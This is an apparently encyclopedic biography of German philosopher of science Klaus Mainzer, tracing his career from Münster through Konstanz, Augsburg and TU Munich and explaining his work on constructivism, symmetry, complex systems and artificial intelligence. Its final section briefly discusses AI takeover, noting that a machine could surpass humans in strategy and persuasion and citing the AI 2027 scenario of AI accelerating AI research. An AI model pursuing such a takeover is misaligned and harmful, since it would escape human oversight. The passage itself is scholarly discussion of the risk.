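# Klaus Mainzer: career, books and academy roles of a German philosopher of science

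## How did a mathematics student at Münster become a philosopher of science?

Klaus Mainzer (born 1947 in Opladen, in the Rhineland) is a German philosopher of science who has written mainly on the foundations of mathematics, on complex systems and on artificial intelligence. He held professorships at Konstanz, Augsburg and the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and since 2020 he has been president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts in Salzburg. Philosophy of science is the study of how the sciences form concepts, justify claims and reach their limits. German has two names for it, and a commentary by Mainzer that Philosophie.ch's *Klaus Mainzer* lists under 1988 has the choice between them as its title: *Wissenschaftsphilosophie oder Wissenschaftstheorie?*

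### Three advisers at Münster

After school and military service, Mainzer studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at the University of Münster from 1968 to 1972, with a scholarship from the German Academic Scholarship Foundation, which supports gifted students. In 1973 he earned a doctorate, with the top grade, for a thesis on mathematical constructivism. TUM's *Klaus Mainzer*, the most detailed account of his career, lists three advisers: Friedrich Kaulbach, Dieter Rödding and Hans-Joachim Nastold.

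Kaulbach was a philosopher who worked largely on Kant, and Nastold was an algebraist and number theorist. Rödding was a logician best known for classifying recursive functions, the functions that a machine can compute by following fixed rules. The University of Münster had been training people in this kind of logic for some time. Its list of mathematics dissertations has four theses under the logicians Hans Hermes and Gisbert Hasenjaeger between December 1960 and May 1961 alone. One is Rödding's own, on the "elementary" functions, a restricted class of computable functions built from simple arithmetic by sums and products of limited length.

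The mixture suited the study of constructivism. Constructivism is a philosophical claim about what mathematical knowledge is, but it depends on what counts as a procedure, which logicians had defined precisely. It also matters to working mathematicians, because a constructivist would reject many proofs in algebra and number theory.

### A proof that constructivists reject

In constructive mathematics, an object counts as existing only if there is a method for producing it. Calder's *Constructive Mathematics* (1979) traced the approach to the belief that mathematical concepts have real meaning only if the human mind can construct them, and noted that the issue had divided mathematicians for more than a century.

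A short classical proof shows where the two sides disagree. It proves that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. (A number is rational if it is a fraction of whole numbers; √2 is not.) The number c = (√2)^√2 is either rational or irrational. If c is rational, the claim is true with √2 as both base and exponent. If c is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives (√2)^(√2 × √2) = (√2)² = 2, which is rational, so the claim holds in both cases.

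Most mathematicians find this argument elegant. A constructivist objects that it doesn't identify the two numbers, because it leaves two candidate pairs and no way to choose between them. The argument fails the standard set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, under which proving that something with a certain property exists requires an algorithm that computes the thing and confirms the property, and proving "P or Q" requires a proof of P or a proof of Q.

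The fault is in the first step, "either c is rational or it is irrational". Traditional logic allows "A or not A" for any statement A, which is called the law of excluded middle. According to the University of Manchester's *Lectures on Constructive Set Theory*, constructive reasoning allows "A or not A" only after someone has shown A or shown not A, and for many mathematical statements nobody has done either. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer was the first to see that this made some traditional reasoning suspect. His student Arend Heyting then worked out a logic without the law, called intuitionistic logic.

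The constructivist rejects the proof here and keeps the theorem, because a better proof is available. Take √2 as the base and log₂9 as the exponent, that is, the power to which one must raise 2 to get 9. Since √2 is 2 to the power ½, the result is the square root of 9, which is 3. And log₂9 is irrational: if it were a fraction p/q of positive whole numbers, 2^p would equal 9^q, and an even number would equal an odd one. Now there is a definite pair, and anyone can calculate both numbers to as many digits as they like. (A deep theorem of 1934 also settles the original question. The number c is irrational, so the second pair was the right one all along.)

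### Kant and the question of computability

Kant, Kaulbach's subject, held that mathematical knowledge comes from constructing concepts. To find the sum of the angles in a triangle, a geometer draws one, extends a side and reasons from the figure, rather than analysing the word "triangle". The result holds for all triangles because the drawing follows a rule that could produce any of them. Kant called such a rule a schema, and its closest modern counterpart is an algorithm. Mainzer (1975) took up this connection in *Objektivität durch konstruktive Verfahren* ("Objectivity through constructive procedures"), whose subtitle gives the aim of making Kant's schematism precise within research on the foundations of mathematics.

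An earlier article, from 1972, is the closest thing in print to his doctoral work. Brouwer, Hermann Weyl and Paul Lorenzen, all critics of standard mathematics, had cited Kant as an authority against formalism, the view that mathematics consists in handling symbols by fixed rules. Mainzer compared Kant's idea of construction with Lorenzen's and with the formalists' and argued that Kant's way of thinking also fits formalism. The claim is plausible because a formal derivation is also something one builds, sign by sign, according to a rule.

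Whether Kant's views support constructivism is disputed. In *Poglądy Kanta na matematykę a konstruktywizm*, Poręba denies that they offer any interesting support for the thesis that a mathematical statement is true only if a constructive proof of it exists or is possible. On this reading, Kant was talking about constructing mathematical concepts, and it does not follow that the objects must be constructible too. If Poręba is right, nothing in Kant rules out the argument about (√2)^√2. The objection weakens attempts to base constructivism on Kant, but it applies less to Mainzer's 1972 article, which had already allowed for the opposing view.

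In Erlangen, Lorenzen had also extended constructivism from mathematics to science at large. In *Konstruktivismus* (posted online in 2017), he described a programme for the philosophy of the sciences and humanities that rebuilds its own vocabulary, and complained that using words such as "empirical", "reality" and "object" uncritically causes confusion. Mainzer, who wrote on Lorenzen's idea of construction at about 25, was therefore reading an author who treated the foundations of mathematics and the philosophy of science as one project.

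Mainzer also did technical work. His six-page paper *Is the intuitionistic bar-induction a constructive principle?* (1977), in the *Notre Dame Journal of Formal Logic*, addressed a dispute among constructivists. Bar induction concerns a tree whose branches are all the endless sequences of whole numbers, and a set of nodes, the bar, which every branch eventually meets. If a property holds at every node of the bar, and holds at any node whenever it holds at all the nodes directly above it, then by bar induction it holds at the root. Brouwer relied on the principle, but it covers all endless sequences at once, and nobody can run through those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* quotes the logician Clifford Spector, who in 1962 thought the theorem behind it "itself questionable", and reports that Georg Kreisel answered no to the related question about bar recursion.

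If every constructive proof contains an algorithm, at least in principle, then asking how much of mathematics can be proved constructively is close to asking how much of it a machine could compute. Mainzer stayed with this question. TUM says that the predictability and computability of the world have been central to his research since his dissertation. That description was written long afterwards, and his papers from the 1970s support only half of it, since they are about proof and their titles hardly mention the world. He returned to proof decades later in the "Proof and Computation" volumes, working with Helmut Schwichtenberg, another of Rödding's doctoral students.

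### Habilitation and fellowship

Mainzer had been an assistant in Münster's philosophy department since 1973, so philosophy was already his job as well as his interest when he completed his habilitation in the subject in 1979. The habilitation is the second, post-doctoral qualification that a German professorship traditionally requires. His thesis, "Space, Geometry and Continuum", applied the constructive methods of his dissertation to geometry and physics.

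Constructivist doubts about mathematics begin to affect physics with the continuum, the unbroken line of real numbers that physics uses to describe space and time. Classical mathematics treats this line as a completed collection of points. For a constructivist, a real number must come with a method for approximating it, and there is no general method for deciding whether two such numbers are equal.

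In 1980 he received a Heisenberg fellowship, a German Research Foundation grant for scholars who have qualified for a professorship but do not yet hold one. The sources conflict slightly over these years. A membership entry, Academia Europaea's *Klaus Mainzer*, lists a "1979 Doctorate" at Münster. This is almost certainly the habilitation, mislabelled, because the longer biography on the same site, also titled *Klaus Mainzer*, puts the doctorate in 1973 and the habilitation in 1979. The earliest of the biographies, the author's note in *Symmetries in Nature* (Mainzer 1988), an article in the Swiss chemistry journal *Chimia*, gives the same dates. The fellowship date of 1980 is much better supported than 1979, as it appears in the *Chimia* note, both Academia Europaea pages and TUM's *Prof. Dr. Klaus Mainzer*.

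### Konstanz, 1981–1988

The University of Konstanz appointed him professor of the foundations and history of the exact sciences in 1981. From 1985 to 1988 he was also prorector, a deputy to the university's head, translated as "vice-rector" or "vice-president" in the English biographies. He won re-election in 1987. He was a visitor at the centre for logic and philosophy of science in Campinas, Brazil, in 1983 and at the Center for Philosophy of Science in Pittsburgh in 1984. The *Chimia* note also lists Rio de Janeiro and Boston.

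Mainzer's books from this period mostly approach foundations through history. *Geschichte der Geometrie* (Mainzer, 1980) covers geometry from antiquity to twentieth-century topology in 232 pages, with attention to its philosophical foundations and its uses in physics and astronomy. A 53-page booklet followed in 1981. According to TUM's *Books*, it reconstructs old problems from a modern point of view, including the Greeks' incommensurable ratios (the discovery behind the irrationality of √2) and Leibniz's infinitely small quantities.

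*Zahlen* ("Numbers", 1983) is a textbook by eight authors, most of them eminent mathematicians such as Friedrich Hirzebruch and Reinhold Remmert. Mainzer wrote the opening chapters, which run from the natural numbers to the reals. Two of his co-authors had ties to Münster: Hermes, and Heinz-Dieter Ebbinghaus, who had taken his doctorate there under Hermes and Rödding. The book was translated into English, French and Japanese, and it is good evidence that mathematicians took Mainzer seriously as a colleague after he moved to philosophy.

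Mainzer and the physicist Jürgen Audretsch edited *Philosophie und Physik der Raum-Zeit* (1988), on space and time in relativity. They also edited a companion book on quantum mechanics, *Wieviele Leben hat Schrödingers Katze?* ("How many lives has Schrödinger's cat?"), which came out in 1990, after Mainzer had left for Augsburg.

### Symmetries of Nature

The largest work of the Konstanz years is *Symmetrien der Natur* (1988), a handbook of about 740 pages. The *Chimia* article summarizes its argument. A symmetry of a figure is a mapping onto itself that leaves its structure unchanged, such as turning a regular hexagon by 60 degrees. Laws of nature have symmetries in a similar sense. For example, Newton's equation of motion keeps its form when one switches from one uniformly moving observer to another. If all coordinates change together, the symmetry is global. If the change differs from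 place to place, the law keeps its form only when a field of force compensates for the differences, and physicists introduce the fundamental forces in this way.

New structure appears when a symmetry breaks. An egg balanced on its end is symmetrical but unstable, and the slightest disturbance tips it to one side. Iron cooled below a critical temperature becomes a magnet with a definite north and south. Mainzer saw the history of the universe as a series of such breaks, with new particles and forces emerging as it cooled.

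Chemistry is the hard case, and the most interesting part of the argument. In quantum mechanics, systems that have once interacted stay correlated even at a distance, so strictly speaking there are no separate molecules. Chemists nevertheless draw molecules with shapes. Mainzer, following the chemist Hans Primas, listed what one has to ignore in order to get there:

1. Treat the speed of light as infinite. Mass then becomes an ordinary, definite quantity.
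2. Ignore the correlations between the system and the radiation around it. This leaves a formula such as C₂H₄ and a mass, but still no shape.
3. Ignore the correlations between nuclei and electrons, on the ground that electrons are so much lighter. The molecule now has a geometry.
4. Ignore the correlations among the electrons themselves. Now there are separate electron orbitals.

Each step gives up some of the symmetry of the full theory, and each step from the second onwards yields something that chemists can draw or name. Chemistry therefore reduces to physics only approximately, and the reduction depends on choices that the chemist makes. Mainzer called these abstractions "epistemic actions", a phrase that still sounds constructivist.

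The cooling iron breaks a symmetry whether or not anyone is watching, while the chemist breaks one by deciding to neglect something. Using the same term for both makes nature look more unified than the physics alone would warrant. Mainzer saw at least part of this problem and warned against confusing reality with its description: "It is the theory which is hierarchical and not nature." He also declined to give symmetry the standing that Kant gave the categories. He saw it as a successful framework for research, but not the only correct one.

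Reviewers in several fields discussed the book. *Buchbesprechungen*, the review pages of a German journal of theology and philosophy, likened it to a march of some 700 pages through natural science and its history. The British Society for the History of Science published a review, *Klaus Mainzer. Symmetrian Der Natur* (1990), and Michael Drieschner reviewed the book for a general philosophy journal in 1992. The book's range is a strength but also a weakness, because it touches on more than a hundred subjects and gives some, such as Navajo and Aztec ornament, only cursory treatment.

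Mainzer summarized the central idea for philosophers in an article of the same year, *Symmetrie und Symmetriebrechung* (1988), and later took the study of symmetry breaking further. In the preface to the English edition, *Symmetries of nature* (1996, electronic edition 2013), he identified two sections of the fourth chapter as where he began studying the methods he later applied to complex systems.

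## What did he build and argue at Augsburg?

In 1988 Mainzer left Konstanz for a chair of philosophy at the University of Augsburg, with a focus on analytic philosophy and philosophy of science. He stayed for about twenty years and made complex systems, previously one theme in his work on symmetry, his main subject.

### Two institutes

Augsburg's philosophers were spread across several faculties and had no shared institute until October 1988, when the university founded an Institute of Philosophy with members from the arts, Catholic theology and law. The university's president, Josef Becker, described its work in the foreword to Mainzer's *Aufgaben und Ziele der Wissenschaftsphilosophie* (1990) ("Tasks and aims of the philosophy of science"). Students of mathematics and physics could take philosophy as a minor, and Augsburg philosophers also taught at Ulm, which had no philosophy faculty.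 The institute officially opened on 20 November 1989 with the inaugural lecture that the booklet reprints.

According to Academia Europaea, Mainzer directed the institute from 1989, served as dean in 1999–2000, and from 1998 also directed an Institute for Interdisciplinary Informatics. TUM lists all his Augsburg posts under 1988–2007, which makes the informatics institute look ten years older than it was. The 1998 date is better supported, since Alma Mater Europaea's *Klaus Mainzer Doctoris Honoris Causa* (2024) also names him as the informatics institute's founding director from that year. The sources disagree on whether his chair ended in 2007 or 2008, but the discrepancy is minor because he took up his Munich post in 2008.

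During this period, Mainzer did research at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1997 and in the electrical engineering and computer science faculty at Berkeley in 2003. The German Research Foundation funded his project on self-organisation from 1992 to 1994, and the Fritz Thyssen Foundation funded his project on complex systems in nature and society in 1998–99.

### The lecture of November 1989

Mainzer began with philosophers' attempts to distinguish science from other kinds of belief. Kant limited scientific knowledge to what people can measure in space and time and connect by cause and effect. He held that anyone who reasons beyond that limit, for instance about the immortality of the soul, can "prove" both a claim and its opposite. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and physicists active in the 1920s and 1930s, proposed a stricter test, under which the meaning of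 a sentence is the method of checking it. Karl Popper objected that no number of white swans can verify "all swans are white", though a single black swan refutes it. He therefore counted a theory as scientific if an observation could refute it.

Mainzer argued against Popper using the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a law by itself predicts nothing. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, predicts how long a fall takes only when combined with other assumptions, such as that air resistance is negligible. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the law and the assumptions are not all true, so a physicist may keep the law and reject the assumption about air resistance.

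Imre Lakatos compared whole research programmes. The better programme makes new and even surprising predictions, and solves the old problems at least as well as its rival. Thomas Kuhn put more weight on the attitudes and interests of research communities. Mainzer used an example familiar to his audience. Referees for the German Research Foundation judge whether a group's programme is advancing or degenerating, and its funding depends on their verdict. He concluded that researchers choose their framework, but that its logical consequences then bind them.

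Lakatos's standard is also a fair test of the programme Mainzer announced in the second half of the lecture, where he presented self-organisation as an idea that could connect the natural and social sciences.

### From critical values to chaos

A laser shows the basic steps. The energy pumped into it is the control parameter, a quantity set from outside. At low energy the atoms emit light independently of one another, as in a lamp. At a critical value this state becomes unstable and the atoms emit light waves in phase. Physicists call such a change of collective state a phase transition. No atom directs the others, which is why the process counts as self-organisation. It doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which isolated systems tend towards disorder, because a laser is an open system that needs outside energy to maintain its order.

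Only a few quantities, called order parameters, are needed to describe the new order. In *Challenges of Complexity in the 21st Century*, Mainzer (2009) used an iron magnet as the example. The iron contains countless atomic magnets, but their average direction is enough to tell whether it is magnetized.

Some systems also have a regime in which prediction fails although strict laws hold. As an illustration, take the logistic map, a textbook model of an animal population:

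next x = r · x · (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and the growth rate r is the control parameter. At r = 2.8 the population settles at about 0.64 from any starting value between 0 and 1. Above the critical value r = 3 that steady state is unstable, and at r = 3.2 the population ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. At r = 4 it is chaotic. Two populations that start almost equal then develop as follows:

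| Step | Start at 0.3000 | Start at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |

At r = 4, a small error on average doubles at each step. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only three or four steps. Henri Poincaré found this sensitivity to initial conditions in the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found it in equations for the weather.

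In a 1989 lecture, Mainzer overstated what chaos shows when he said that the old principle "same causes, same effects" does not hold universally. It does hold in the logistic map, where starting twice from exactly 0.3 gives the same numbers twice. Chaos refutes a different principle, that *similar* causes have similar effects, and Mainzer had the wording right by 2009. In the lecture he also treated chaos and complexity as interchangeable, although the logistic map has only one variable and so shows that chaos does not require a complex system.

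Others had developed this theory, and Mainzer credited them. His footnotes cite Hermann Haken's 1978 book on synergetics (the study of how parts cooperate to form order), Ilya Prigogine, and Lorenz's papers of 1963 and 1964. Prigogine had won a Nobel Prize in 1977 for work on order in open systems. The online claim that Mainzer was "the first" to examine mathematical models of self-organising systems such as cellular automata and neural networks is therefore wrong. He traced cellular automata to John von Neumann, and in *Complex Systems, Nonlinear Dynamics, and Local Activity Principle* (2016) he again listed Prigogine and Haken among the earlier approaches. Alma Mater Europaea more accurately writes in its biography that he "elaborated" such models.

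### Against total planning

Mainzer gave the lecture eleven days after the Berlin Wall opened. He told his audience that they were watching the collapse of a supposedly scientific nineteenth-century worldview, which had assumed that someone could plan the course of history. He called it a naive fiction that a good ruler, a vanguard or a party could know everything and therefore plan everything, because the real world is too complex.

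This is a sound argument against *total* planning, because if small disturbances can grow without limit, no planner can foresee every consequence. But it does not explain why the planned economies failed and the market economies survived, because markets are complex systems too. Mainzer's own economic examples of the butterfly effect were fickle consumers, speculation in land and raw materials, and the stock market crash. Friedrich Hayek offered a more specific explanation, that prices combine scattered knowledge no central office could collect. Mainzer cited Hayek, but only for a general description of complex phenomena.

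He also hoped that such models would help people encourage innovation and avoid chaos. In a passage from *The Self-Organizing Economy*, quoted in the Bactra Review's review of the book, the economist Paul Krugman accuses many complexity writers, including Prigogine, of presuming that self-organisation is good. Mainzer mostly avoided this mistake, since in his account the same process can produce a boom or a crash.

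He was just as suspicious of central control in the university. He argued that philosophy can no longer rule the other disciplines or give them a finished list of values, because no single discipline can determine what people should do. He saw philosophy as a citizen in conversation with the sciences, rather than their queen ("regina") or handmaid ("ancilla"). It can contribute judgement, which he understood as the ability to see a particular problem in its whole context. The new institute, with members from different faculties, was meant as a start.

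### *Thinking in Complexity*

Mainzer carried out the lecture's programme in *Thinking in Complexity* (1994), the book that made his name. The first edition sold out in less than a year, according to the publisher's description of the second edition (1996). The fifth edition (2007) has chapters on matter, life, the brain, computability, artificial life and intelligence, economies, and culture and society. TUM lists translations into Japanese (1997), Chinese (1999, with a second translation in 2011), Polish (2007) and Russian (2009).

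The central claim is that common principles explain how order emerges in all these fields. Mainzer applied the physics of open systems to matter and life, explaining that plants and animals can build up order because the sun supplies energy. He described the brain as a system of neurons with none in command, in which perceptions and thoughts correspond to patterns of cells firing together. In his account, consciousness arises when a group of cells represents a state of the brain itself, so that a person who sees a green tree is also aware of seeing it. He drew a partly ethical lesson for society, that people should be "both cautious and courageous" because small interventions can have large effects.

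Mainzer's boldest claims are about the mind. By 2009 he was writing that nonlinear dynamics can explain even "qualia", the felt quality of experience. But he conceded in the same article that the neural equations behind individual thoughts and decisions were still unknown. A correlation between firing patterns and experiences would be a real discovery, but it would not explain why the patterns feel like anything.

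Reviewers liked *Thinking in Complexity*. Anutosh Moitra called it "outstandingly readable" in *The Industrial Physicist* in 2004. In a mathematical review journal the same year, Albert A. Mullin described it as "a wonderful resource for intuitive basic ideas in the need of rigorous formulation", which praises the ideas but also makes a serious criticism, that they lack rigor. Both quotations come from promotional pages, so they probably reflect the more favorable parts of the reviews. The economist J. Barkley Rosser also reviewed the book in 1997, for a journal on discrete dynamics.

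The Polish logician Witold Marciszewski (2007), in *Computational Dynamics of Complex Systems*, discussed it at greater length. He presented himself as an appreciative reader who lacked the expertise to check everything, and raised two problems, the first being the word "complex". Every system consists of related parts, so "complex system" comes close to meaning "complex complex object" unless the term is reserved for nonlinear systems. Philosophers still argue about this. Henschen (2021), in *Essay Review*, discussed a book on whether complexity is a new phenomenon or only a new label.

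The other problem concerns the subtitle, which had changed from the "complex dynamics" of matter, mind and mankind to their "computational dynamics" by the fourth edition of 2004. Marciszewski asked whether Mainzer meant that *all* mental activity is computation. He pointed to a theorem that the logician George Boolos had proved in about a page. A proof in a weaker logic would need more symbols than anyone could write down, and in 2007 no computer program could find the short proof. Marciszewski left open whether such human insight is itself a hidden algorithm.

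### Local activity and the work with Leon Chua

In 2003 Mainzer stayed at Berkeley in the faculty of Leon Chua, an electrical engineer known for his work on nonlinear circuits. They wrote two books together. *The Universe as Automaton* (2011) is about cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by simple rules depending on their neighbours. Stephen Wolfram had studied them mainly through computer experiments, but according to TUM's summary, Mainzer and Chua wanted analytical models that give exact answers. They also asked whether treating the universe as digital has limits.

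The second book, Mainzer and Chua's *Local activity principle* (2013), addresses a gap in the theory of self-organisation, namely what must be true of a single element for patterns to form in a uniform medium of identical elements.

Chua's answer is a condition on energy. Take an element at rest, with its power supply switched on, and disturb it slightly. Let v(t) be the small change in voltage and i(t) the small change in current flowing into it. The signal energy that the element has absorbed by time T is

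E(T) = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) · i(t) dt

An element is locally active if some small disturbance makes E(T) negative at some time, which means the element has given out more signal energy than it took in. Otherwise it is locally passive. The extra energy comes from the power supply. A tunnel diode, for example, has a range in which a higher voltage produces a lower current. If raising the voltage by 0.1 volts lowers the current by 0.05 milliamperes, the product of the two changes is −0.005 milliwatts, and the diode amplifies the disturbance.

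Nonlinearity alone is therefore not enough. An ordinary diode is nonlinear, but its current rises with the voltage, so it absorbs small disturbances. A medium made entirely of passive elements and connections smooths out differences until it is uniform.

Instability is not enough either, because the elements can be stable when taken singly. Chua used the term "edge of chaos" for elements that are locally active and yet return to rest when isolated. If one connects such elements so that substances or charges diffuse between them, the uniform state can become unstable and a pattern can form. Alan Turing had described a case of this in 1952. To say that the uniform state "became unstable" describes what happened, whereas local activity identifies the property of the elements that made it possible. (The phrase "edge of chaos" is older. Christopher Langton used it in 1990, in a looser sense, for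 cellular automata.)

Chua developed the core of the theory before he and Mainzer collaborated. Marko Robnik, a physicist who spoke at the Maribor ceremony in 2024, credited both men with developing it, but according to the abstract of a 2013 chapter with the same title as the book, *Local activity principle*, Chua "discovered and defined this principle" in circuit theory. Mainzer mainly extended and interpreted it. Mainzer and Chua state that the principle can be proved at least for reaction–diffusion systems, in which substances react and spread. They then apply it to cosmology, through the local symmetries of particle physics, and to financial and social systems.

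These extensions are much less secure. In Chua's definition, "local" refers to small disturbances around a resting state, while a local symmetry in physics is one whose transformation may differ from place to place, so the shared word does not establish that the same mechanism is involved. In economics, it is unclear what quantity would replace voltage times current, and without one nobody can check whether a trader is locally active.

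### Prediction or analogy?

Mainzer himself warned in 1989 that his social examples were models that hold under particular conditions, and that the mathematics still rested on heavily simplified assumptions. Twenty years later Mainzer described a deeper difficulty. Physicists can often start from equations for single particles, but no one has equations of motion for single people. He proposed a statistical way around this:

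1. Choose variables that describe people's situations and attitudes, such as the region they live in.
2. Estimate the probability that a person changes from one state to another.
3. Derive an equation for how the probability of each overall distribution changes over time.

A model of this kind for migration between two populations can lead to a stable mixture, separate ghettos or endless movement. It can be tested against data if someone has measured the probabilities.

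Traffic is the best case for the theory. The control parameter is the density of cars, which a road authority can measure, and above a critical density small disturbances grow into jams. Finance is an intermediate case. Mainzer argued, as Benoit Mandelbrot had in the 1960s, that the normal distribution, on which much of standard finance rests, badly underestimates extreme price changes. The Dow Jones index fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution fitted to ordinary trading days. With a better distribution, one can estimate how often crashes occur but not when the next one will happen.

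Mainzer's account of politics offers little beyond analogy. The 2009 article treats majority opinions as order parameters that form in a more or less "heated" situation (his quotation marks), but he offered no way to measure the heat. In his 2024 speech in Maribor, printed by Alma Mater Europaea, he described the French and Russian revolutions and the collapse of the Eastern Bloc as phase transitions at critical values of economic, social and political parameters, without specifying the parameters or their values. Such an account would fit any revolution after it has happened, and Lakatos would have asked for a new prediction.

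Mainzer did not claim to have one. He said in the same speech that political transitions do not follow natural laws, because people can influence them, and that the theory provides early warnings of possible futures rather than forecasts of single events. That aim is reasonable, because many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a critical point, and ecologists and climate scientists look for this slowing in their data. A political version would need some quantity that people had measured regularly before earlier collapses, and a count of how often it gave a false alarm.

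## What did he do at TU Munich, and what has he argued about artificial intelligence?

Mainzer moved to TUM in 2008 as professor of philosophy and philosophy of science and held the chair until he became emeritus on 1 April 2016. The main subject of his books gradually shifted from complex systems to computers, data and artificial intelligence.

### Philosophy for engineers

Mainzer's chair came with the directorship of the Carl von Linde Academy, which taught philosophy, ethics and social science to engineering and natural science students. According to the news service idw, the industrial gas company Linde AG had endowed the academy to mark an anniversary. TUM's president opened it in May 2004 with a speech about what new knowledge is for and whether people must set limits to it (Herrmann 2004, in *Die Carl von Linde-Akademie*).

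Mainzer explained the need for such teaching in an interview in the university magazine TUMcampus (2008). He said graduates get a shock in their first job, when engineers have to work with business graduates and computer scientists with psychologists. He planned a course on systems thinking, a "young academy" where leading researchers would teach especially good students, and a master's degree in the philosophy of science and technology. In the Carl von Linde-Akademie's course programme, *Angebote für Studium und Lehre* (2010), he presented its courses as a remedy for degrees that critics found too much like school.

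From 2009 to 2014 he was also a principal investigator in CoTeSys ("Cognition for Technical Systems"), a research cluster based mainly at TUM. Its engineers analysed parts of human perception and intelligence to build machines that respond to their surroundings, such as self-driving vehicles. TUM also lists a 2011 project of his called "Philosophy Meets Robotics".

In 2012 Mainzer became founding director of the Munich Center for Technology in Society (MCTS), which extended the idea from teaching to research. The center was part of the strategy TUM submitted to the German Excellence Initiative, a national funding competition between universities. According to TUM's *Munich Center for Technology in Society launches first research projects* (2013), one project would study whether robotics in the home could let older people go on working. Another was meant to produce early warning systems for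 large and controversial building projects, such as Berlin's new airport and the Stuttgart 21 railway station. The research groups competed with one another, and the best were to become established after five years.

Mainzer almost certainly directed the centre until 2014, though some biographies give 2016. The author's note for the second edition of his best-known AI book, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mainzer, 2019), gives 2012 to 2014. The University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Sabine Maasen* lists the sociologist Sabine Maasen as director from 2014 to 2020, and the bookseller Akademibokhandeln dates her start to April 2014. The 2016 date probably comes from TUM's career table, which groups all his Munich posts under 2008–2016. In 2021 TUM founded a Department of Science, Technology and Society on the centre's groundwork, as TUM's *The STS Department* explains, and more than 70 of the centre's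 researchers moved there.

TUM made him an "Emeritus of Excellence" in 2016. Since 2019 he has also been a senior professor at the University of Tübingen, in the science faculty and the Center for Advanced Studies.

### Books on computers and big data

Mainzer had written about computers long before he joined TU Munich. *Computer – neue Flügel des Geistes?* ("Computers: new wings of the mind?", 1994) covers program-controlled computers, expert systems and neural networks in 882 pages. In a 1999 book on computer networks, he called for knowledge management to be a "humanistic service", an idea he later applied to AI. In his 2003 introduction to AI, he predicted that intelligent systems would become a more urgent ethical challenge than genetic engineering. This was a good forecast for its time, since a year later TUM's president still chose stem cells as his example of a hard ethical question.

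*Leben als Maschine?* ("Life as a machine?", 2010) is about whether equations can predict living processes as they predict physical ones. Mainzer followed the question from systems biology to robots that develop their own kind of intelligence by having a body. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper, reviewed the book on 23 November 2010.

In *Die Berechnung der Welt* ("Calculating the world", 2014), Mainzer examined the belief that big data makes explanation unnecessary. The journalist Chris Anderson had argued in *Wired* in 2008 that correlation is sufficient when there is enough data. One example in TUM's summary of the book is Calico, a company Google founded in 2013 to lengthen human life, reportedly by searching large amounts of medical data for patterns instead of studying the causes of ageing.

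Some invented figures show what is wrong with relying on correlation. Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 95 of 100 recover (95%) | 360 of 400 recover (90%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) |
| All patients | 295 of 500 recover (59%) | 400 of 500 recover (80%) |

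The drug looks harmful in the totals, but patients in both groups do better with it. Half of all the patients are mild cases, so the recovery rate would be (95 + 50)/2 = 72.5% if everyone took the drug and (90 + 40)/2 = 65% if no one did. Having a thousand times as many patients would not change the percentages.

The correction also assumes that the cases were mild or severe *before* treatment, which the table doesn't show. If the drug had turned mild cases into severe ones, adjusting for severity would hide that harm. The same numbers therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the drug affected severity.

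Mainzer (2025), in *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI"), traced the dispute back to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that people merely get used to seeing one thing follow another, as thunder follows lightning. Kant saw causal laws as hypotheses formed by reason and tested by experiment. Mainzer sided with Kant and distinguished causal inference from causal learning. Causal inference starts from a causal model and works out what would happen if someone intervened. Causal learning builds a model of causes from observations and experiments, and needs extra assumptions about the laws of the field. He wrote that statistical learning without such knowledge is "blind", however much data and computing power it has.

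This is still correct in 2026 for purely observational data, and no advance in AI could change it. It applies less well to current AI systems, because their training texts contain a great deal of causal knowledge that people obtained by experiment, and AI agents can run a program, change something and see what happens.

### When will the machines take over?

Mainzer's best-known book on AI is *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial intelligence: when will the machines take over?"). The first edition (Mainzer, 2016) opens with a businessman whose phone, Susanne, reminds him to exercise and whose car drives him to Frankfurt while he reads the newspaper. But for his next trip to Tokyo, he wants a hotel with human staff.

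Mainzer proposed a working definition of AI in which a system is intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. Its degree of intelligence depends on how independent it is, how complex the problem is and how efficient the method is. Animals, cars, factories and power grids can all qualify. The usual definition of AI, as the simulation of intelligent human thought and action, leaves "intelligent" undefined and makes humans the standard.

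This answers part of the title question, because machines have long been ahead of humans in some abilities, such as data-processing speed, without needing consciousness. He pointed out that engineers succeeded at flight once they understood aerodynamics, and that jet aircraft do not fly as birds do. The definition is weak because it has three scales and no rule for combining them, so it cannot rank a slow system that solves hard problems alone against a fast one that needs help.

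His introduction makes two points about superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but does not predict when it will arrive. The first is that even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of logic, mathematics and physics, which faster computers do not change. His standard example is the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

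Mainzer derived Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem from the fact that no computer program can decide, for every program, whether it stops. If a formal system could prove every mathematical truth, a computer could decide this by searching through the system's proofs until it found one showing that a given program stops or one showing that it doesn't.

These limits are real, but they offer little comfort to anyone who fears a takeover, because people can't solve the halting problem either. A machine could surpass humans in research, strategy and persuasion without breaking any law of logic. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI 2027* summarizes in German the scenario of the same name, which describes how superintelligence could arrive within this decade. The main step in that scenario is AI that speeds up AI research, which Mainzer's argument from logic does not address.

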